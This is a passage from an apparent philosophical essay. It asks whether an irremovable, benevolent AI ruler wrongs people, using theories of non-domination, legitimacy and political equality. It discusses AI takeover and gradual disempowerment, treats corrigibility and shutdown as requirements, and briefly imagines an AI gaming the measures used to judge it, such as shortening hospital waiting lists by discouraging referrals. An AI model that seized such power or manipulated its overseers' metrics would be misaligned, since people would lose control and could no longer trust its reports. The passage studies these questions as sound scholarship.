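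Sparrow also considers an AI that comes with a guarantee never to want to harm anyone. He admits that this case strains republican intuitions, but he thinks people remain subject to the machine's will if it could destroy them whenever it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to destroy them. He doubts that engineers could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a mind so limited would still be an agent. Fixed motives would also be dangerous, because the AI's idea of people's interests might be wrong and nobody could correct it.

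He concludes that people have strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. But he allows that there may be circumstances in which they should agree to become an AI's pets, so he leaves open that some benefit could compensate for the loss of freedom.

Much of this argument rests on the assumption that nobody could resist a superintelligence. But intelligence alone is not enough for domination, since a highly intelligent system that could only answer questions, and could not deceive the people who asked them, would have no power to interfere. Bales imagines that AI systems have come to run armies and economies, and finds it fairly clear that they could then control people if they wished. He also notes that some AI systems might set up institutions to limit their own power over humans. Republicans disagree about whether that would help. Lovett and Pettit report that some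 think a person must control the power herself, directly or indirectly, while others accept constitutional limits or protectors who take her side. But if AI systems could repeal the limits whenever they liked, the limits would amount to self-restraint, which republicans do not count as control.

Some philosophers reject the premise that domination by itself makes people less free. Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could crush everyone nearby but spends his days foraging and meditating. Kramer agrees that the giant dominates his neighbours, but denies that he makes them less free. Simpson observes that much depends on the wording. "She won't interfere, but she could" invites Pettit's conclusion, while "she could interfere, but she won't" invites Kramer's.

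Pettit replies that being under someone's power gives a person two reasons for concern. One depends on how likely the powerful party is to interfere. The other is that she is under its power, however unlikely interference is. In the equal-welfare case, the AI never governs badly, so only the second reason is left. Anyone who rejects that reason will find nothing wrong with the contented country on republican grounds.

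### A ruler that cannot want to interfere

Pettit's theory has an exception that matters for Sparrow's guaranteed AI. Normally a check on someone's power has to come from outside him, but Simpson notes that Pettit also accepts an internal check if it makes the person unable to act, as a phobia does. A man too terrified of heights to climb a ladder has no power to enter his neighbour's house by an upstairs window, whereas a man who merely thinks burglary wrong has that power because he could change his mind.

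An AI whose concern for people was a conviction, even a very firm one, would be like the honest man. To be like the man with the phobia, it would need an aversion to harming people that withstood every argument and every attempt to edit it. An AI with such an aversion might live alongside people without dominating them, so Pettit's theory does not imply that every possible superintelligence is a master.

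A ruler is less likely than a neighbour to qualify for this exception. Governing consists largely of interfering, through taxes, prohibitions and prisons, so the AI's designers could not disable interference altogether. If they made the AI unable to act against a popular vote, people would control it, and it would be close to the removable ruler. If they instead made it unable to act against people's interests, someone or something would have to decide what those interests were in each new case. If the AI decided, the residents would still depend on its judgement for almost everything. An irremovable AI with wide discretion therefore dominates people even if it is incapable of malice.

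Engineers who could rewrite the AI's aversions would also have power over everyone it governed, much as the critic of Adelstein's hand-over feared. If nobody could yet rewrite them but somebody might one day discover how, Pettit would say that people faced a risk of domination but were not yet dominated. He distinguishes what an existing agent can do from the possibility that a dangerous agent will appear. People should take that possibility as seriously as its probability warrants.

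### Whether a machine can be a master

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans tend to present domination as a relation between agents. An avalanche can kill a skier or block a road, but it isn't an agent, so it doesn't dominate anyone. If AI systems aren't agents either, Sparrow's argument doesn't apply to them.

Pettit's own account of agency isn't very restrictive. In his 2026 paper, a system is an agent if it can reliably achieve some goal across a range of circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He had groups of people in mind, such as a town council that makes new plans as situations arise, or a team of beach lifesavers with a few plans ready for cramp, currents and rocks. He thinks either could dominate, and that the lifesavers would if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. By this standard, an AI that drafts laws and adjusts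 the budget in response to events is clearly an agent, and a much narrower system that only decided who could open a bank account might be one too.

Pettit adds that a dominator must know about its power, because someone who has no idea that he could interfere is, strictly speaking, unable to. An AI that controlled a city's water supply without representing that fact would not dominate the city. But a ruling AI could hardly govern without representing what it can do. One could dispute whether such a representation amounts to knowledge, though Pettit's definition of an agent does not mention consciousness.

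Bales discusses a stricter view, that something has goals only if it "gives a damn" what happens, and that only an embodied creature with a place in a social world can do so. He doubts that this settles the matter, because engineers might build systems that do give a damn, and a system that doesn't might still pursue goals in a looser sense that makes it a threat.

If AI systems aren't agents, the dominating party may be whoever is behind them. *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, takes this view of AI used in fields such as healthcare and treats the developers as dominating. Maas, by contrast, argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that some AI systems do dominate citizens, because the liberties people need to function as equals increasingly depend on such systems. *Digital Domination* (2025) holds that people must be able to call both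 the algorithms and their developers to account. The disagreement matters less in these cases than it might seem to, because a patient who cannot contest a decision lacks control whichever party she blames.

The domination view is harder to apply if no agent is behind the machines. Suppose thousands of separate systems, each pursuing its owner's sales or savings, together determine rents, wages and what people read. They would be like consumers, who, as Lovett and Pettit point out, jointly move prices without forming any joint will. Pettit counts impersonal arrangements as dominating only in the derived sense that they help some agents to dominate others. People could therefore lose control of nearly everything without having a master. The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe is not quite like this, because it still includes states and companies, which are organised agents that could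 dominate people who no longer controlled them. But the smaller the role of agents with a will in gradual disempowerment, the weaker the domination view's objection to it.

Machines without wills might even help make people free. Simpson suggests in passing that they could one day protect people from one another without that protection depending on anyone's intentions, which no human police force can do.

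### Whether everyone dominates everyone

Simpson's main objection is that republican freedom is impossible. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere with him alone, though any two of them could. If one is eager to interfere and the other two are kind, the slave depends on each kind master's continued refusal to join in. If all three are kind, two of them would have to change their minds to endanger him, but he still has reason to keep their goodwill. Simpson concludes that the slave is unfree in both cases, and that everyone who lives among other people is in the slave's position.

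Republicans can't easily deny that loose groups have power, because they rely on the people's power to resist the state. Simpson presents this as a dilemma. If people who have not yet organised have the power to stop a government, they also have the power to attack any individual, so everyone is dominated by her fellow citizens. If they don't have that power, nobody can check the state, which then dominates everyone. Niko Kolodny raises a similar objection in a 2023 book.

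Lovett and Pettit reply that a group can do something together only under certain conditions. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past homes where any two residents could overpower her. A thousand residents would make 499,500 such pairs. But a pair would have power over her only if the two residents were in a position to know of each other's wishes and find a plan. In a healthy society, a would-be mugger who sounds out the neighbours runs a serious risk of exposure. Citizens are better placed to resist a coup, because they have organisations ready to lead the resistance, shared norms that justify it and often memories of earlier protests. Because of the same norms, people would turn against anyone who tried to raise a mob against one person.

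Kolodny objects that ignorance is a weak outside check, and that people would probably discover their joint power in time. Pettit accepts the second point but says it shows only that domination is likely to arise, not that it already exists.

This reply works better for a city than for a village. Simpson's example is a Dalit, a member of India's lowest-ranked castes, who draws water from a well in a village where everyone has sincerely given up caste prejudice. The villagers know one another, and if they all turned against him they could easily arrange an attack. They seem to be what Lovett and Pettit call a "capable team". If so, the man is unfree even though his neighbours wish him well, which many people will find absurd.

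Republicans can accept that organised majorities sometimes dominate. Lovett and Pettit describe a Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them orders him out, the rest will help. They dominate him even if no one gives the order. This seems right, and it implies that a society can govern itself by majority vote and still leave some of its members unfree.

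Even so, an irremovable AI ruler differs from a crowd of fellow citizens, because it needs no accomplices and doesn't have to find out who else is willing. The argument against the AI survives if Lovett and Pettit's reply succeeds, as it mostly does for large societies, but is seriously weakened if the reply fails. Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's inner restraint, which he calls civic virtue. Someone who accepts this needs a further reason for thinking that an AI's virtue could never be enough. She might say that other citizens can step in when one citizen's virtue fails, but nobody could step in against the AI. That is a good reason for caution in practice, but it concerns the risk of bad rule, which the equal-welfare case excludes.

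### One wrong to a people or many to its members

In his 2026 paper, Pettit is willing to assume that if the domination of a group matters, it matters because of its effect on the individuals in the group. Each resident of the contented country can say that the AI could interfere in her speech, her work or her savings, and that she has no control over whether it does. Each person's complaint can be described separately. By the strict test for a distinct wrong, then, mass domination is many individual wrongs with a common cause, and there is no additional wrong beyond them.

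But the cause is collective, because no citizen can check a modern state alone. Each is free only because the people can check it together. A republican would reject the individualist's comparison with a flood wall that nobody misses while the river stays low, because a ruler, unlike a river, can choose whether to do harm. A closer comparison is a town below a dam whose owner could open the gates at will. The residents have a complaint about his power even if he never opens them.

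Whole peoples can also be unfree in something like Pettit's sense. He says, as the Princeton Alumni Weekly reports, that the American colonists had reason enough to revolt because the British Crown could tax them without their consent, even though it did not always do so. He also argues that peoples should be free from domination by one another. But Lovett and Pettit hold that a state is an agent in its own right and a people is not, because citizens disagree too much to form consistent judgements. An AI that could overrule a parliament at will would therefore dominate an organised body as well as millions of individuals, though in Pettit's view the domination of that body would matter only because of what it meant for the individuals.

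Bales's galactic example shows what the domination view leaves out if we add a barrier that no AI can cross and that protects everyone's basic liberties on Earth. No human then has a master, so nothing is wrong on this view, but humanity has still lost its influence over the rest of the galaxy. Anyone who thinks this loss wrongs people needs another explanation of why.

### Removable and irremovable rulers

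The domination view treats the removable and irremovable AI rulers very differently, even if they pass identical laws. The removable AI is like the friend with the key to the drinks cabinet, because it may tax people and forbid them things only on terms they control. Simpson infers from Pettit's theory that elections aren't strictly necessary. Another method, such as analysing what people search for and post online, could replace voting if it revealed their preferences as accurately and gave each person equal influence, provided that citizens were ready to resist a government that ignored the results. A people could thus give up most of the practice of self-government and remain free in Pettit's sense.

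The residents would have to stay ready to resist, and a comfortable people might lose that readiness. Lovett and Pettit warn about "apathetic" democracies, whose citizens are so well provided for and entertained that they no longer care about abuses or support those who protest. After forty years of short hospital queues and rising dividends, residents might still have the legal right to dismiss the AI but no longer expect each other to join a protest if it refused to go. The AI would then dominate them, even though no law had changed.

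The irremovable AI dominates the residents from the first day. Whether this wrongs them in the equal-welfare case depends on why freedom from domination matters. Lovett and Pettit say that republicans usually value it for reasons of personal well-being. If it matters only for those reasons, republicans end up close to the individualist, who thinks other goods have already made up for the loss. Others, such as the Kantian philosopher Rainer Forst, think that people are owed freedom from domination regardless of how it affects their well-being. Only a view like his clearly gives the residents a complaint despite their comfort.

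Approving AI rule by referendum would do little to remove the domination. The drinker who lends out his key can get it back a day after he asks, but voters who choose an irremovable ruler can never take back their power. They choose freely when they vote but are unfree afterwards. People who voted against the AI, and everyone born later, did not make even that one free choice.

The committee of seven dominates everyone else just as the AI does, and its members are clearly agents. Kolodny would still distinguish the two cases. He thinks the deeper complaint is about ranking below someone else, and that a person can rank below only another natural person. If he is right, the committee's subjects have a complaint that the AI's subjects lack.

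## The view that the wrong is rule without legitimacy or equality

Suppose a retired judge starts holding trials in her living room. She hears both sides, knows the law and makes fewer mistakes than the court in town. She convicts a burglar and locks him in her cellar for six months. The court would have given him the same sentence, and the cellar is no worse than a prison cell. Most people would still say she wronged him, because she had no right to sentence anyone.

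She lacks legitimacy, the moral right to rule. Many political philosophers would say that an AI ruler also lacks it, however well it governs. If they are right, the residents of the contented country have a complaint like the burglar's, which doesn't depend on how well their lives go or on Pettit's idea of freedom.

Legitimacy in this sense is different from public acceptance. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the word as sociologists often do, to mean a widespread belief among people subject to power that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. He points out that the public might refuse to accept the rule of even a perfectly benevolent AI. Conversely, many people once believed in the divine right of kings, but their belief did not give any king a right to rule. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that writers on automated decisions often confuse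 legitimacy with public acceptance, fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. The judge in the living room could have all of these and still have no right to imprison anyone.

### Why good ends are not enough

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, explains why good results might not settle the matter. He writes mostly about systems that already affect what people see online, who gets a loan and how long a prisoner stays in jail. He argues that any power some people have over others faces three objections, however they use it. It threatens individual freedom. It puts one party above another, so they no longer relate as equals even if the stronger one is kind. And when a few people shape the terms on which everyone lives, without in some sense expressing the will of the whole, the population no longer determines its own affairs.

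Lazar allows that a great enough benefit might outweigh these objections. But he holds that answering them fully requires power to serve good ends (the "what" standard), and its holders to follow proper procedures ("how") and have the authority to hold it ("who"). Proper procedures include treating like cases alike, giving people reasons they can understand, letting them contest decisions, and being open to dismissal for persistent misconduct.

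Lazar's example of the "who" standard comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities hoped phone apps could find people whom a patient had met but could not name. The apps would only work properly with a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had developed, and the companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not feed into manual contact tracing. Lazar thinks that even if they struck the right balance, the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries. Abiri makes a similar point about Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what to remove from its platforms. He argues that better procedures can justify how Meta makes those decisions, but not its authority to make them.

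Lazar also observes that someone can have great power over a population but very little over any one person in it. Suppose a million people are each equally likely to vote for either of two candidates, independently of the rest, and a system raises each person's chance of choosing the first candidate from 50 to 50.2 per cent. The system changes only about one vote in 500, so hardly anyone has much to complain about. But it adds 2,000 votes on average to a total that normally varies by only about 500 either way, so the first candidate now has about a 99.997 per cent chance of winning. As with the flood wall, an individualist could still describe this as a loss to each person, since each voter has lost a free election.

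Arneson would reject Lazar's starting point. He would say that power is unobjectionable if it produces the best results. Who is right depends on what could give anyone a right to rule, and the best-known answers to that question have very different implications for AI.

### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz gave the answer most favourable to AI. He starts from the reasons people already have. A woman who takes three medicines, for example, has a reason to avoid dangerous combinations, and she will do better by following her pharmacist's instructions than by reading the research herself. Raz generalises this in his normal justification thesis, which holds that one party normally has authority over a person if she would better follow the reasons that apply to her by accepting its directives as binding than by deciding for herself what to do. The directive must also replace her own weighing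 of those reasons. If the woman reconsidered each morning whether to follow the instructions, she would lose most of the benefit of having a pharmacist.

Authority of this kind varies with the subject and the person. The pharmacist has it over pills but not over holidays, and he may have none over a customer who is a toxicologist. Raz also excludes matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well, such as whom to marry. Someone who thinks that making a people's laws is such a matter could accept his thesis and still deny that an AI had authority over them.

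Otherwise, the AI does well by Raz's thesis, which compares obeying a ruler with deciding for oneself. Each resident of the contented country has reasons to contribute to hospitals, drive safely and keep rivers clean, and she acts on them better by obeying the AI's laws than by deciding for herself. The thesis doesn't rank one good ruler above another, so the AI doesn't have to outperform a democracy, and it doesn't matter that residents can't remove it.

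It is hard to know whether the AI meets the test. Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* points out that, on this account, people don't need to follow an authority's reasoning, but they do need to be able to judge its record. Rost thinks this would be very hard if the ruler were far more intelligent than its subjects. Its policies might change society so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without them. It could also anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it. If residents judged health policy by waiting lists, for example, an AI could shorten the lists by persuading doctors to refer fewer patients.

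In the equal-welfare case the AI does nothing of the kind, but we know that only because we stipulated it. The residents have to judge by what they can see. Even if the AI rules well, they have no reason to obey it if they can't tell whether it does. So Raz's account gives the AI a right to rule only where residents have some independent way of checking its work.

### Experts and bosses

Raz's critics would object that even an excellent pharmacist may not force anyone to swallow pills. David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone should be in charge because she knows best. He was arguing against epistocracy, rule by the people most likely to decide correctly. Its defenders reason that some political decisions are better than others by a standard independent of how people make them, that some people are better at finding the good ones, and that those people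 should therefore rule. Estlund is willing to accept the first two claims but denies that the third follows.

He thinks that political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. They might suspect that highly educated people share some hidden bias that does more damage than their education does good. Even if unproven, that suspicion is a reasonable ground for refusing to be ruled by graduates. Giving everyone a vote avoids the problem because it doesn't rank anyone's political judgement above anyone else's.

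An AI ruler partly escapes this objection. Ranking it above all of humanity insults no particular group of people, just as nobody is insulted by a calculator's skill at multiplication. But people could reasonably disagree about whether its values were sound, and a devout resident might doubt that a machine could understand what is sacred to her. Estlund's condition concerns what people could reasonably accept, so even a trustworthy AI would fail it unless its merits were beyond reasonable doubt.

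Thomas Mulligan argues in *Social Theory and Practice* that no government meets Estlund's standard. If reasonable objections defeat epistocracy, he says, they also defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement. Someone who has read the research on voter ignorance, for example, has a fairly good reason to object to majority rule. Estlund would reply that democracy has less to justify because it makes no offensive comparison between citizens. This reply works well against rule by graduates, but it is weaker against rule by an AI that compares everyone with itself and treats all humans alike. Anyone who uses Estlund's standard against an AI ruler therefore needs to explain what makes an objection reasonable in a way that does not also rule out elections.

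### Reasons and deliberation

John Rawls applied a similar idea to constitutions. He held that political power is legitimate only when its holders use it according to a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. On the most basic questions, they must also justify their decisions by "public reason", meaning reasons that other citizens can follow and could accept whatever their religion or philosophy. A minister who defended a law on voting rights only by citing a private revelation would fail this test, even if the law was good. Chung and Schiff, in *AI and the Social Contract*, distinguish explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent. Rawls is concerned with hypothetical consent, so for him legitimacy does not depend on how many people actually approve.

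The AI might fail because its reasons are beyond the citizens' understanding, but Rawls would still object to the constitution even if the AI could explain every tax in words a twelve-year-old could follow. He counted the right to vote and to hold office among the basic liberties of free and equal citizens, and the contented country has taken away any vote that can change anything. In his late work on international justice, he used the term "benevolent absolutisms" for states that respect human rights but deny their members a meaningful role in political decisions, and he did not count such states as well-ordered. The contented country fits this description almost exactly, and would fit it just as well if its ruler were no cleverer than its people.

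Jürgen Habermas holds that a law's legitimacy depends on the process that produces it. Free and equal citizens must be able to arrive at the law through discussion, in institutions set up for that purpose. If an AI could predict without error which laws citizens would pass after a year of open debate, and enacted them immediately, the laws would match those of a well-run democracy and everyone would accept the reasons for them. Habermas would still have grounds to object, because no debate had taken place and the citizens had not authored the laws that bind them.

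Rost thinks a superintelligence fails Habermas's test because it takes no part in human communication. That seems hasty, since people already argue with conversational AI systems. The trouble in the contented country is that arguing makes no difference unless the AI decides it should. Parliament could win every debate with the AI and still not change a single line of the budget. If an AI only drafted bills, and citizens debated them, changed them and rejected some, Habermas would have much less to object to.

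### The debate on rule by algorithm

Governments began to use algorithms for public decisions long before anyone could have built such a ruler. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher asked whether this practice undermined legitimacy. He used "algocracy" for systems in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He explicitly set aside the possibility of machines seizing control because he was interested in tax offices, courts and regulators.

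Danaher distinguishes the hiddenness concern, that officials collect people's data in secret, from the opacity concern, that nobody can follow how an algorithmic system reaches its results. His own argument is about opacity. He holds that legitimate procedures must let people take part in public decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both.

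Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses. The company's software puts each item wherever there is free shelf space, so very different products end up side by side. This wastes less space and speeds up orders. Everybody knows what the system is for, but no worker could find anything without its directions. Danaher fears that officials could likewise make one sensible improvement after another to public decision-making until no one could navigate the resulting system without help.

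Danaher says that the authorities can't respect citizens as moral equals unless citizens can examine and challenge the factors that lead to a decision, though they don't need to understand every detail. He thinks that knowing what a system is for isn't enough. A taxpayer, for example, would need to know more than that an algorithm selects the people most likely to be evading tax.

Danaher doubts that resistance is the right response, because algorithms bring real benefits. They can help an understaffed tax office catch evaders, and careful designers might make them less biased than officials. He also doubts that governments can keep the benefits and restore understanding. If experts reviewed the algorithms on everyone's behalf, ordinary citizens would have to defer to the experts, which is epistocracy again. If each citizen had a personal AI assistant, they might simply defer to the assistant.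 He notes that strong players could be a handicap in the human-computer chess teams of the time because they second-guessed the machine too often. Danaher thinks that legitimacy depends on both results and procedures, so he leaves open that better results might sometimes be worth some loss of understanding.

Human officials are also partly opaque. A magistrate may not know how much a headache affected the sentence she passed, and the defendant doesn't know either. If opacity were enough to destroy legitimacy, few courts would be legitimate.

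Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public. A minister who closes a hospital and conceals her reasons, for instance, fails to give her constituents the explanation she owes them and prevents them from contesting the decision. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these rights and obligations in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that the usual standards apply to them with less force. Critics of algocracy need new grounds for saying that it is illegitimate.

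Volkov's argument has little force in the cases Danaher had in mind. If a tax office uses an algorithm, its officials still owe taxpayers an explanation. The argument has more force in the contented country, where no officials are left to owe anything. Lazar thinks an AI system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. It doesn't also have to be a moral agent. If Lazar and Volkov are both right, an AI could have enormous power over people and owe them nothing.

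That would not give the AI a right to rule. Something that can't have duties probably can't have rights either, so its laws would be like orders from a talking volcano. People might obey out of prudence, or because the orders matched what they ought to do anyway, but they would have no duty to obey the volcano itself. But a volcano doesn't wrong the people it frightens, so a ruler can lack legitimacy without anyone having a complaint against it.

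### Rost's six requirements

Rost applies a wider range of standards than Danaher does, and the ruler he considers has a much more modest role than the one in the contented country. He imagines a superintelligence with a limited task, such as checking whether countries are complying with a treaty. It sincerely tries to do its job, and human institutions can suspend or replace it and must periodically renew its mandate. He tests it against six requirements, applying each first to a human institution.

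| Requirement | Human comparison | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Fails; needs new theory |
| Non-domination: people can contest and control what it does | The European Commission | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: it takes on only what lower levels of government can't do | National parliaments' objections to draft EU laws | Fails; better institutions might help |
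| Resilience: government survives if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better institutions might help |
| Accountability: it must explain itself and face sanctions | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |

Rost says the four failures would persist in any system that fitted his description. Under subsidiarity, even a limited mandate could grow, because the superintelligence does nearly everything better than human institutions, which gives each legislature a good reason to hand it one more task. Even if every transfer went through a proper vote, the legislatures would end up with little to do.

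He also argues that three of the requirements (legitimacy, accountability and non-domination) would stop working as separate safeguards. A central bank may deliberate in secret, but legislators can still question its governor, and the government can decline to reappoint her, so the other safeguards still work when one is weak. With a superintelligence, all three would fail together if its overseers couldn't understand and judge what it was doing.

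Rost's verdict on legitimacy depends on a distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. A system is opaque if people lack access to its reasoning or the tools to interpret it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, with warnings about its limits. COMPAS was a simple statistical model, but defendants could not examine how it worked because its maker claimed trade secrecy. A system is incomprehensible if people could not follow its reasoning even with full access. A patient reader can follow a 200-page court judgment because she and the judge think in broadly the same way. Rost thinks that a superintelligence would often be incomprehensible, because it would govern better by thinking in ways that humans cannot. He accepts that if the problem turned out to be only opacity, engineers might solve it, and the failure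 of legitimacy would no longer call for new theory.

But a solution that is hard to find can still be easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number may take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying them with a calculator. An AI might devise a pension reform that no human would have thought of, and then give reasons for it that an ordinary legislator could verify. Other decisions might depend on weighing ten thousand small effects at once, and have no short explanation. So an AI could meet Rawls's demand for public reasons in some areas of government but not in others.

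Rost considers the objection that he has rigged the test. He took his requirements from democratic and republican theory, which assumes that people can follow and challenge what their rulers do, and then applied them to something that by definition outthinks everyone. He replies that a rigged test would fail every institution alike, whereas central banks largely meet the accountability requirement and sentencing software partly fails the legitimacy one. This is a weak defence, because all the institutions he cites have human minds in charge, so they can't show whether the standard is fair to a different kind of mind. Human institutions could vary in how well they meet the standard even if no superintelligent system could ever meet it.

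His other reply is better. He admits the assumption and asks whether each failure is the fault of the AI or of the theory. Political philosophers never had to say what would count as justifying a decision to people who could not understand it, because no ruler had ever been in that position. Rost has good grounds for saying that existing theories of public reason can't justify such a ruler's authority. That leaves open whether those theories are right to require reasons that people can understand. Someone who follows Raz would say that a good enough record could take the place of such reasons.

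### Being nobody's inferior

Some philosophers think democracy matters because it keeps anyone from being another person's inferior. Niko Kolodny holds that people have a claim against standing below someone with greater power or authority over them. This claim is especially important in politics, because political decisions are hard to escape and the state can enforce them. If everyone has an equal opportunity to influence those decisions, no citizen has to regard another as her political superior.

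This explains the value of a vote better than its tiny chance of deciding an election does. A citizen's vote counts the same as a millionaire's or a general's. If she alone lost it, she would rank below everyone else, however unlikely her vote was to change a result.

Thomas Christiano holds that institutions have to treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. This is difficult because people disagree about what equal treatment is. Suppose one district is healthier than another. Some residents think equality means spending the same on each person, while others think the less healthy district should get more, and each group tends to favour the view that suits it. No health budget will look equal to everybody, but everybody can see whether they have an equal vote on it. To deny someone that vote is to tell her publicly that her judgement or her interests count for less.

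Daniel Viehoff compares citizens with friends. Suppose two friends disagree about where to go on holiday. One is richer and could get her way by refusing to pay for anything else. If they value being equals, she won't use that advantage. They might toss a coin instead, and then each has a reason to go along with the result even if she thinks it mistaken, because overriding it would put her above her friend. Viehoff bases the authority of democratic decisions on a similar concern for equality. He also thinks we can reject rule by experts without doubting their expertise, just as one friend may know more about hotels without being entitled to choose them all.

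### When everyone is equally subject

These ideas do not obviously count against the contented country. Its residents have equal influence over the budget, because none of them has any. In a democracy, ministers, judges and senior officials have far more power than other people, and philosophers like Kolodny have to explain why that doesn't make everyone else inferior. An AI could govern without ministers, so on this view its subjects might be more equal than the citizens of any past or present democracy.

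Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automated decisions in government promote freedom and equality, if these consist in the absence of human domination and hierarchy. For example, applicants for housing have reason to flatter an officer who can decide cases as she pleases, and to fear her moods, but they have no such reason when software applies the same rules to everybody.

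The contented country may be less equal than it looks. The AI weighs parliament's opinions, so members of parliament may have more influence on it than a nurse or a bus driver does. Anyone who could rewrite the AI would have power over everyone else. Lazar points out that governing includes shaping the power relations among the people governed. An AI that let employers sack workers at will would give employers power over workers, even though both were equally subject to the AI.

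To test the idea, suppose that nobody has special access to the AI, nobody can alter it, and its laws prevent any resident from becoming another's superior. Whether anything is still wrong then depends on whether the AI itself can be someone's superior. The rowers on a slave galley are also one another's equals, but their relation to the captain is still wrong.

Kolodny thinks that a person can be inferior only to another natural person, so he has to say that the AI is not like the captain, and he would find no complaint of inferiority in the purified case. He could still object to the way the AI came to power. If a few engineers installed it without asking anyone and then died, generations of residents would live under a decision those engineers had made for everyone else. But if the AI had gained power through many small steps, with no small group deciding for the rest, even that complaint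 would be hard to support.

Christiano might say that taking the vote from everybody doesn't respect equality. In his view equality matters because each person's interests matter, so it doesn't justify making everyone worse off merely to make them equal. This would be a good objection if the residents were worse off, but in the equal-welfare case other goods have already made up for whatever they lost. His requirement that people be able to see that they are being treated as equals gives him a better answer. The AI has to choose between equal spending and extra money for the less healthy district, and residents who disagree with its choice can't tell whether it has given their interests equal weight. Even if it published every figure it used, they couldn't determine from the figures which kind of equality is right. Rost notes that people ruled by something far more capable than themselves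 might be unable to recognise equal treatment even when they received it.

The resulting complaint is weaker than that of someone who alone has no vote, because rule by the AI does not imply that one resident's judgement is worth less than her neighbour's. At most, it implies that none of the residents judges as well as the AI does, which may be true. They could accept this as an adult accepts losing to a chess computer, and still want some way of knowing that the AI was giving everyone the same consideration.

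On Viehoff's view, people can be no one's inferior and still have no duty to obey. Two friends who let an app choose all their holidays remain equals. But if one ignores the app and books herself a different hotel, she hasn't put herself above the other, as she would by overriding a coin toss they had agreed on. Likewise, the residents may have no complaint of inferiority, even though the AI lacks the authority that a democratic law gets from citizens' regard for one another. Some duty to obey might still arise indirectly. If everyone else kept to the AI's water restrictions in a drought, a resident who filled her swimming pool would be treating herself as an exception, and so wronging her neighbours rather than the AI.

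Sparks and Jayaram also describe another view, on which equality and freedom require a valuable relationship with the people in power, not just the absence of superiors. An applicant may prefer a fair-minded housing officer to fair software because the officer can listen to her and answer as a fellow citizen. On this view, removing all human rulers removes the danger of hierarchy but also a relationship worth having. It is harder to explain why that loss would wrong anybody, since people can lose valuable relationships without anyone owing them a replacement.

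The philosopher Sean Donahue agrees that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to an AI, but he argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that another does. Under AI rule, a people, as opposed to the individuals in it, would not have an adequate opportunity to build up a record of moral achievement. This objection does not depend on anyone being above anyone else, and the loss it describes falls on the people as a whole.

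### Legitimacy, equality and the four variants

The complaints based on Rawls, Estlund and Kolodny, by contrast, belong to individuals. If the AI has no right to tax the residents, each resident can complain that it has no right to tax her, just as the burglar can complain that the judge had no right to lock him up. Inferiority is a relation to someone else, but a particular person still stands in that relation. We would miss these wrongs if we looked only at how well people's lives went. But by the strict test they are not distinct from individual wrongs, because we can still list them one resident at a time.

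The removable AI does fairly well on nearly every account. Raz would value the power to dismiss it mainly as a check on its performance. Rawls and Estlund could accept it as a policy that citizens have chosen and can reverse, as long as those citizens can follow the reasons for the AI's most important decisions. Kolodny could point out that everybody has the same chance to help dismiss it. Habermas would have more doubts, because it is hard to say that the residents make their own laws if they haven't discussed one in thirty years and have merely never got round to voting the AI out. Danaher would also worry about whether they still took part.

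These theorists disagree about the irremovable AI. Raz's account supports the AI's rule in matters where it does better than people would on their own and they can tell that it does. Rawls and Habermas would reject its rule, as would Estlund unless no reasonable person could doubt its merits. Christiano would object that residents cannot see themselves treated as equals, while Viehoff would say that equality gives them no reason to obey. Kolodny is the only equality theorist who seems to have no complaint.

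Holding a referendum before handing power to an AI would add little to the legitimacy of its rule. For Raz, a ruler's authority comes from the service it provides, and a vote doesn't improve that service. Rawls and Estlund require a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, and an outvoted minority, however small, may reasonably refuse to give up their vote for ever. Habermas could regard the decision to hand over power as legitimate if real public debate led to it, but the laws the AI made afterwards would still not come from public debate.

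The committee of seven does no better than the AI on any of these accounts, and on some it does much worse. Raz would treat the two alike if they governed equally well. For Rawls, both are benevolent absolutisms. But the committee also ranks the political judgement of seven people above everyone else's, the kind of comparison that Estlund thinks people can reasonably reject. The philosophers of equality condemn the committee because it gives millions of people seven superiors. On their view, the residents would be better off under a machine, provided that no one controlled it. If seven engineers could rewrite the machine whenever they liked, those engineers would be the residents' superiors, just as the committee members were.

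## The view that collective self-government is a good of its own

If nobody controls the AI ruler, it gives no resident a human superior, so Kolodny has no complaint about it. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* (2022), Adam Lovett (not the Lovett who writes with Pettit) and Jake Zuehl think something of value would still be lost, because people would no longer govern themselves. They imagine a reliable deity who creates an algorithm for legislation. People enter the current state of society, and it produces perfectly just laws. Lovett and Zuehl think a country that replaced its legislature with this algorithm would lose something of value, even though everyone would be equally powerless under it and an algorithm probably can't coerce anyone. A country with serious injustices would still have weighty reasons to make the change.

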